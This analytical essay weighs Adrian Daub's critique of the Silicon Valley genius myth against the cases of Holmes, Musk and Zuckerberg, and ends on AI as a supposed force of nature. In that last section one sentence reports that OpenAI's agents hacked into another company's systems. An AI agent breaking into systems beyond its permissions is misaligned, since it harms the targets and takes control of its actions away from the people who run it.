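Elizabeth Holmes was 19 when she founded the company that became Theranos in 2003, and she left Stanford the following year. She promised a machine that could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Investors put in more than $700 million, and the company's valuation peaked at about $9 billion. The machine, which she named the Edison, never did more than about a dozen kinds of test, and did those unreliably. The Economist's *The rise and fall of Elizabeth Holmes, Silicon Valley's startup queen* describes how Theranos secretly used conventional devices, some of which it had modified, for most of the other tests.

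Holmes's story was persuasive partly because people had heard it before. She wore black turtlenecks like Jobs's, and magazines called her the next Steve Jobs. Ken Auletta, who profiled her for The New Yorker, told the New Statesman that he writes a lot about disruption and that Theranos aimed to be a disruptor. Her board eventually included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, neither of whom knew much about blood testing. Holmes refused to reveal how the technology worked, and people who believed she was a genius could take this as a sign that she had something to protect.

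Daub says less about Holmes than some of his reviewers do. In the 2018 article, he mentions Theranos once, saying that people in the Valley can "lie on behalf of a company like Theranos without any taint whatsoever". Prosecutors had charged Holmes with fraud that June, so this was already untrue of her, though Daub was writing about everyone who moves on from a failed company to another job. In the book, she appears in his discussion of dropping out. According to one reader's review on Goodreads, he asks what she dropped out into and answers that she had $1 million from a very rich family friend and help from her father. The friend was presumably Tim Draper, a venture capitalist whose daughter had been her childhood playmate. She also kept Stanford's help, since Channing Robertson, her engineering professor there, joined the Theranos board.

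According to another Goodreads reader, Daub also makes a weaker argument, that Holmes might have been more ethical if she had stayed for her ethics course. The reader objects, surely rightly, that such courses do not make people ethical. Thiel, for example, has degrees in philosophy and law from Stanford, yet he is one of Daub's main targets.

Current Affairs' *Selling The Miracle Machine* (2018) blames the way investors fund innovation. It argues that to raise money, Theranos needed a single visionary whose abuses could pass for signs of genius, and that having one guaranteed the work would fail. It also claims that a democratically run Theranos could have revolutionized blood testing. That is optimistic, because a drop of blood from a finger is too small for many tests and is often contaminated with fluid from the surrounding tissue. But if employees could have contradicted Holmes safely,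 they might have stopped the company from giving patients unreliable results.

A jury convicted Holmes in January 2022 of defrauding investors, though not patients, and a judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. Many in the Valley disowned her. Start-up founders had already sung "Theranos doesn't represent, we are better" in a venture firm's 2016 holiday video. Griffith (2022), who recalled the video in The New York Times, argued that the trial had shown otherwise. The Valley has a partial defence, because most specialist biotech investors stayed away and much of the money came from rich outsiders such as Rupert Murdoch and the Walton family. But this fits Daub's idea of imaginative capture, since the Valley's story about founders worked best on people who lived elsewhere and could not judge Theranos's machine.

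Holmes used the founder-as-genius story to raise money without a working product. Jobs and Zuckerberg had products that worked, so her case does not prove that the story was all they had.

### Who founds companies?

The dropout story implies that the best founders are young. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues tested this in *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020), using US government records on 2.7 million people who founded companies between 2007 and 2014 and hired at least one employee. The founders' average age was about 42. For the fastest-growing 0.1 percent of companies, it was 45, and a 50-year-old founder was 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old to found a company in that group. Vivek Wadhwa and colleagues surveyed 652 American-born founders of technology and engineering companies for *Education and Tech Entrepreneurship* (2008) and found that 92 percent had a bachelor's degree.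 Neither study rules out that young dropouts are more common among the very few founders who become household names, but leaving college to imitate them is poor advice for anyone else.

Evidence on family wealth is less direct because it comes from inventors rather than founders. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell and colleagues linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children of the richest 1 percent of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families, and early test scores explained only a small part of the gap. Money probably matters at least as much for starting a company as for filing a patent.

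City Journal accuses Daub of misdescribing the people in tech. It says he appears to think venture capitalists throw money indiscriminately at white, upper-class Stanford graduates, and cites 2020 staff figures in response. White employees made up 41 percent of staff at Facebook, 51.7 percent at Google, 53.2 percent at Microsoft, 34.7 percent at Amazon and 50 percent at Apple, an average of about 46 percent.

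These figures would refute a claim that most tech workers are white, but they include employees such as Amazon warehouse workers, and the sentence City Journal quotes is about "companies run by a bunch of white boys from the same Stanford frat". By contrast, a 2018 report by RateMyInvestor and Diversity VC on nearly 10,000 founders with venture funding found that 77 percent were white, about 18 percent Asian and 1 percent Black, and that fewer than one in ten were women. White founders were overrepresented, though Daub's phrase still exaggerates.

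The quoted sentence, about boys whose company makes billions or collapses depending on how well they get along, may be about friendship between founders rather than a funding strategy. On Philosophy Talk, Daub recalled writing that René Girard's theory, in which people copy their desires from one another, might be literally true only of young men who start a company together. The quoted sentence reads like part of that argument. Snapchat fits it. Three members of one Stanford fraternity started the company, fell out, and ended up in a lawsuit that the company settled for $157.5 million.

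City Journal also objects that Daub never explains how the industry created so much wealth so quickly. He can show that the genius story is badly supported without explaining that. But his claim that family money and university contacts help founders succeed needs evidence too. Many Harvard students in 2004 had well-off parents, and hardly any of them founded a well-known company. On the radio, Daub credited the Department of Defense and Stanford with putting Silicon Valley where it is. Their role helps explain why the region is rich, but not why Facebook beat MySpace.

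Zuckerberg's fortune is also poor evidence of genius. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, so a small early lead can grow into an enormous one. A founder who was slightly better than his rivals, or who started slightly earlier, could end up thousands of times richer.

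## Elon Musk and what the name of genius excuses

Daub worries that the founder-as-genius myth makes a few rich men harder to hold responsible, which does more harm than making people overrate them. People demand that a company answer for its conduct only if they believe that ordinary standards apply to it, that it is strong enough to do harm, and that it could have acted differently.

Imaginative capture weakens the belief in ordinary standards. Founders can also deny their strength by posing as underdogs. Daub said on Philosophy Talk that tech leaders love stories in which they are giants whom Lilliputians are trying to tie down. The industry draws on René Girard partly for this purpose. He held that crowds unite by turning on a scapegoat. If a criticized CEO is a scapegoat, his critics are a mob, and nobody has to consider what they say.

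Daub thought the most damaging stories were those that make change look inevitable, because they let people "abdicate responsibility". Someone who believes an app was coming anyway won't ask who chose to release it or who is getting rich from it. But inevitability is hard to reconcile with genius. Uber's founders deserve little credit for ride-hailing if it was bound to happen, and they could have done it differently if it took their genius. In practice, companies can cite genius to claim credit and inevitability to avoid blame. Dispatches' *Slipping Into Something More Comfortable*, a review of Daub from the left, quotes his remark that Twitter gladly took responsibility for the protests in Cairo's Tahrir Square, but "Nazis are someone else's problem".

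Daub was asked what question he would put to a tech CEO before Congress, and he said he would ask Uber how much room its drivers have to "fail better". A founder's failed company can count as experience, but a driver whose ratings fall too low loses access to the app.

### The cave diver

The case against Musk that reviewers of Daub's first book had in mind began in Thailand in June 2018, when floodwater trapped 12 boys and their football coach in a cave. Musk sent engineers and a miniature submarine. Vernon Unsworth, a British cave explorer who took part in the rescue, told CNN that the offer was a publicity stunt and that Musk could "stick his submarine where it hurts" (Sharma, 2019, *The case of the pedo guy tweet*). Musk, who then had about 22 million Twitter followers, called Unsworth a "pedo guy". He deleted the tweet and apologized, then told a BuzzFeed reporter by email that Unsworth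 was a "child rapist".

Unsworth sued over the tweets and asked for $190 million. *Tesla boss Elon Musk wins defamation trial over his 'pedo guy' tweet* (Groom and Parsons, 2019) reports that a Los Angeles jury unanimously rejected the claim in December 2019 after about 45 minutes. The reviewer in Current Affairs, not Daub, cites the case as proof that an "aura of genius" lets Musk get away with vile behaviour.

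The verdict in Unsworth's defamation suit is a weak example of the name of genius excusing Musk. One of the jurors, Carl Shusterman, explained the verdict in Claims Journal's *Elon Musk Beats Back Defamation Lawsuit Over Insulting Tweet* (2019). Musk had not named Unsworth, and the judge had told the jury that a defamatory statement must clearly be about the person suing. Musk also testified that he did not believe Unsworth was a pedophile, and his lawyers called the tweet heated rhetoric, according to SWFI's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Found Not Liable in “Pedo Guy” Defamation Trial* (2019). A jury could accept all of this without thinking that Musk is a genius. An unknown man could have used the same defence, though he probably could not have hired the same lawyers and would not have been sued for $190 million.

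Musk's reputation better explains why a carmaker was involved in a cave rescue. People on Twitter had asked him to help, and one of the lead divers encouraged him to keep developing the submarine as a backup. The Thai official in charge called the submarine sophisticated but not practical for the mission. Offering help was reasonable, but when a man who knew the cave said the device was useless, Musk attacked the man's character. Many of Musk's followers had no way to judge the submarine for themselves.

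### The Fremont factory

Current Affairs' other example is Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. It says Musk was allowed to keep the factory open in May 2020 while other businesses had to close. This is wrong, because the factory had stopped making cars on 23 March. Musk's offence was restarting production before Alameda County permitted it.

California's governor had said that some manufacturing could resume on 8 May. But CU Anschutz's *Elon Musk's battle to reopen Tesla's Fremont plant may shape his legacy* explains that the stricter rule applied where state and county rules differed, and the county still classed the 10,000-worker factory as nonessential. Musk sued the county, threatened to take Tesla out of California, and called furloughed employees back to work. On 11 May he announced on Twitter that Tesla was breaking the county's rules. "I will be on the line with everyone else,"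 he wrote, asking that if anyone was arrested, it be only him. The police arrested nobody. A week later Tesla officially resumed full production, according to KQED's *Tesla Reopens, But Battle Between Carmaker and Alameda County Isn't Over* (2020).

Daub analyses this episode in *What Tech Calls Governing*, which Suhrkamp published in German in March 2026 as *Was das Valley herrschen nennt* and Stanford University Press published in English that August. In the extract published by the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, he argues that Musk offered himself as a "sacrificial lamb" for workers whom he was in fact exposing to a dangerous virus, while the officials trying to prevent infections became the villains. County records later showed about 450 cases among the factory's workers between May and December 2020, but not how many caught the virus at work.

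This is a good reading of the tweet. Musk posed as an underdog by promising to stand on the assembly line, which was the position of the people who would bear most of the risk. Crandall, Brown and McMahon describe a related trick in *Magicians of the Twenty-first Century*, which takes its title from a 2012 speech in which Musk urged Caltech graduates to become magicians. They argue that such talk makes Musk look like the source of his companies' achievements and hides the hard, often badly paid work behind them. Musk did mention the workers at Fremont, unlike in the talk of magicians, but only to speak for them.

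Daub goes too far in places. He writes that Musk was never on the line and "just tweeted that he was", but the tweet was a promise about the future, and Daub gives no evidence in the extract that Musk broke it. He also says Musk disregarded the will of the people, but the county's order came from an interim health official, according to InsideEVs' *Alameda County Blinks, Allows Tesla To Begin Manufacturing Cars At Fremont Again*. An elected governor had already relaxed the state's rules. Still, the order was binding, and the official probably knew more about infections than Musk did.

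Daub also doesn't claim that genius got Musk off. A less brilliant man might have done as well with the same factory, friends and lawyer. Closing the factory for good would have lost the county thousands of jobs, and Bloomberg's *Musk reopens Tesla's California plant, dares county to arrest him* (2020) reported that the US Treasury Secretary and several CEOs backed Musk after he threatened to leave. It also noted that the lead lawyer in Tesla's suit against the county had recently helped him beat Unsworth, and suggested that his earlier escapes had emboldened him.

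The rest of Daub's chapter on the pandemic is more about genius. Musk's admirers begged him on Twitter to invent a cure, while he was calling the panic over the virus "dumb". He promised California's hospitals ventilators but sent them breathing machines of a kind used for sleep apnea. Daub treats this as a blunder, which is a little unfair, because US regulators had loosened their rules that March so that hospitals short of ventilators could use such machines for some Covid patients. He is more convincing when he says that Silicon Valley's apps and 3D printers did not end the pandemic. But he contrasts the tech industry with the experts too sharply. Moderna, which made one of the main vaccines, was a venture-backed company that had never brought a product to market, though it also depended heavily on government scientists and money.

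### Does it matter whether Musk is any good?

Daub's chapter on genius in the first book mocks the idea of Musk as a Randian hero, according to Dispatches, whose reviewer thinks the mockery misses the point because it leaves a false impression of billionaires intact. In the reviewer's view, Musk matters because he really does some engineering, which leads people to think that billionaires in general design things. The reviewer says that most of the 50,000 or so people who own the largest share of the economy have never been engineers or scientists, but own companies that employ engineers.

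This objection is serious because it would hold even if Musk were as brilliant as his admirers think. It would then be stronger, since a real engineer makes a better advertisement than a fraud. But the reviewer lacks evidence that people generalize in this way. Someone may admire Musk and still resent landlords and hedge-fund managers. Musk has also become a much less useful advertisement since 2025, when his work for Donald Trump made him unpopular with most Americans.

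The journalist Helen Lewis takes the question of ability more seriously than either of them. Her book *The Genius Myth* (2025) ends with Musk. In The Irish Times' *Maybe Elon Musk is quite gullible*, an interview about the book, she said he is "not purely a lucky idiot" and that his personal qualities helped Tesla and SpaceX succeed. So did public money, including a NASA contract that rescued SpaceX at its lowest point. She objects to the step from "I've done something extraordinary" to "I'm an extraordinary person", after which people expect everything he does to be brilliant. The ancient idea of a genius as a spirit that visits someone seems healthier to her, because the spirit may not come next time.

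Musk's record in the pandemic and in government fits this account well. In March 2020 he predicted that the United States would have close to zero new COVID-19 cases by the end of April, but by then it was recording more than 20,000 a day. Before taking charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump set up in January 2025 to cut the federal bureaucracy, he spoke of saving $2 trillion. DOGE helped push out many federal employees, but total federal spending rose that year.

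Musk's abilities have sometimes carried over from one field to another, which is a difficulty for Lewis. He had made his money in online payments and had no training in rocketry when he founded SpaceX, and anyone who told him to stick to software would have been wrong. But building rockets cheaply and building electric cars have a lot in common, and neither has much in common with epidemiology or running a welfare state. A good record in one field is a reason to hear someone out in another, but not to ignore the people who already work there, and it doesn't entitle Musk to call a stranger a pedophile.

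Lewis also suggests that of two people with equal achievements, the bigger narcissist is more likely to be called a genius. If so, the label partly rewards the behaviour that it later excuses. The Free Press's *Is Anyone a Genius?*, introducing another interview with her, asks whether Musk's genius excuses his offensive behaviour or causes it. The answer makes little difference to whether he is responsible. Even if the same stubbornness built SpaceX and reopened the factory, the Tesla workers who caught the virus did not benefit from SpaceX's rockets.

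### From persuasion to "raw power"

In his first book, Daub treated the tech industry mainly as a teller of persuasive stories. By 2026 he thought the stories had stopped working. "Their power of persuasion has run out; raw power remains," he writes in *What Tech Calls Governing*. The change had begun to show by January 2021, when he said on Philosophy Talk that the campaign for Proposition 22, the measure on drivers' employment status, amounted to Uber and Lyft admitting that they were like tobacco companies.

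The new book opens with a billboard beside Highway 101 that reads "Your AI agent needs a workflow engine". Daub has no AI agent and cannot tell what the sign is supposed to make him do. In Gazetteer SF's *Adrian Daub knows what tech wants from politics*, he said that ten years earlier he could usually imagine the customer such a billboard was meant for. He no longer can, and he takes this to mean that the companies have lost interest in the public. Governing people involves hearing back from them, but the tech elite, he says, wants "control without responsibility". In the 2010s the big companies feared regulation, he writes in *The Billboards of Silicon Valley*, an extract from the book, and in the 2020s they have either beaten the regulators or bought them.

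A billboard that baffles a professor of literature may be clear to the software managers who drive past it, so it is weak evidence for such a large change. The bigger problem is that the change conflicts with Daub's earlier argument. If persuasion has run out, then imaginative capture has mostly failed, and Musk's power in 2025 cannot have depended on the public's belief in his genius. It depended on money, his ownership of Twitter and the president. The myth may still matter to investors and to the founders themselves, but it can no longer be the founders' main protection.

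Daub now says a good deal about founders' feelings, too. He traces the change to the lockdowns, when executives found themselves under the same rules as everyone else and "perceived being the same as others as persecution". On Straight White American Jesus, he limited this claim to bosses and investors. He had found that Trump gained few votes in San Francisco, San Mateo and Santa Clara counties between 2020 and 2024, while more people stopped voting. Those results are useful evidence against a general move to the right in Silicon Valley, but they don't show that the men at the top moved because they felt humiliated. In 2020 Daub had confined himself to how founders present themselves, and tweets and interviews are much better evidence of that than of private motives.

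In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified before Congress after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He was 33 and had run the company for 14 years, yet a CNN headline called the hearing his "growing up moment". Current Affairs quotes the headline as a sign of how indulgently the press treated him. Daub thinks Zuckerberg instead learned that he had a reason to move towards the Republicans. Democrats' questions about monopoly raised the prospect of breaking up the company, while Facebook could easily satisfy Republicans' complaints about bias against conservatives by changing its algorithm.

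The incentive was real, and in January 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, which conservatives had long attacked. But Daub misremembers the hearing. He says Zuckerberg spoke to Facebook's leaders afterwards of an existential threat, which was "very clearly about Elizabeth Warren's question". Warren was not on the committees that questioned Zuckerberg. He made the remark at a staff meeting in July 2019, when she was running for president and promising to break up Facebook. The parties were also less neatly divided than Daub's account requires. At the 2018 hearing, Lindsey Graham, a Republican, asked Zuckerberg whether he had a monopoly, and Zuckerberg said it didn't feel like one.

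Daub then suggests that Zuckerberg turned to the metaverse, a virtual world that people would enter through headsets, partly to prove to himself that he was a genius. He calls it "an $80 billion life crisis". Meta's virtual-reality division did lose about that much from 2020 to 2025, although it also makes smart glasses. Daub's explanation is harder to believe, because Zuckerberg bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014, when he was 29 and four years before his first hearing. He also had a commercial motive. Meta reaches its users through phones that Apple and Google control, and in 2022 it estimated that Apple's new privacy rules would cost it $10 billion that year, so it might reasonably want a device of its own.

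The metaverse is a better example of unaccountable power than of wounded pride. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so shareholders who disliked the project could sell their shares but not stop him. Investors accepted that arrangement when Facebook went public in 2012, presumably because they trusted the founder's judgment more than their own.

### AI as a force of nature

In May 2026, Daub applied his old argument about inevitability to AI. He told Straight White American Jesus that tech leaders describe it as "a force of nature, or a divine force", and so become bystanders to their own power. But people chose where to lay railway lines and whom to license to print books, and they will also decide how to use AI. He thinks predictions of doom make the same mistake of leaving out politics. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, similarly accuses the heads of OpenAI and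 Anthropic of warning about their products as if they were passive witnesses. The criticism is fair to anyone who treats catastrophe as fate, but many people who fear AI want governments to restrict it, which is a political demand. Human decisions also don't guarantee human control. Barrett mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems in July 2026. OpenAI is responsible for the agents because it decided to run them, but that is different from having chosen the attack.

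In the same interview Daub called AI a "more-or-less-okay plagiarism technology" and complained that it is never ready. That estimate proved too low. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new. Daub had been more careful in September, when he told Gazetteer SF that he was a literature professor and would not say what AI can and can't do. His critique doesn't depend on the low estimate, because who decides how to use AI matters more as AI becomes more capable.
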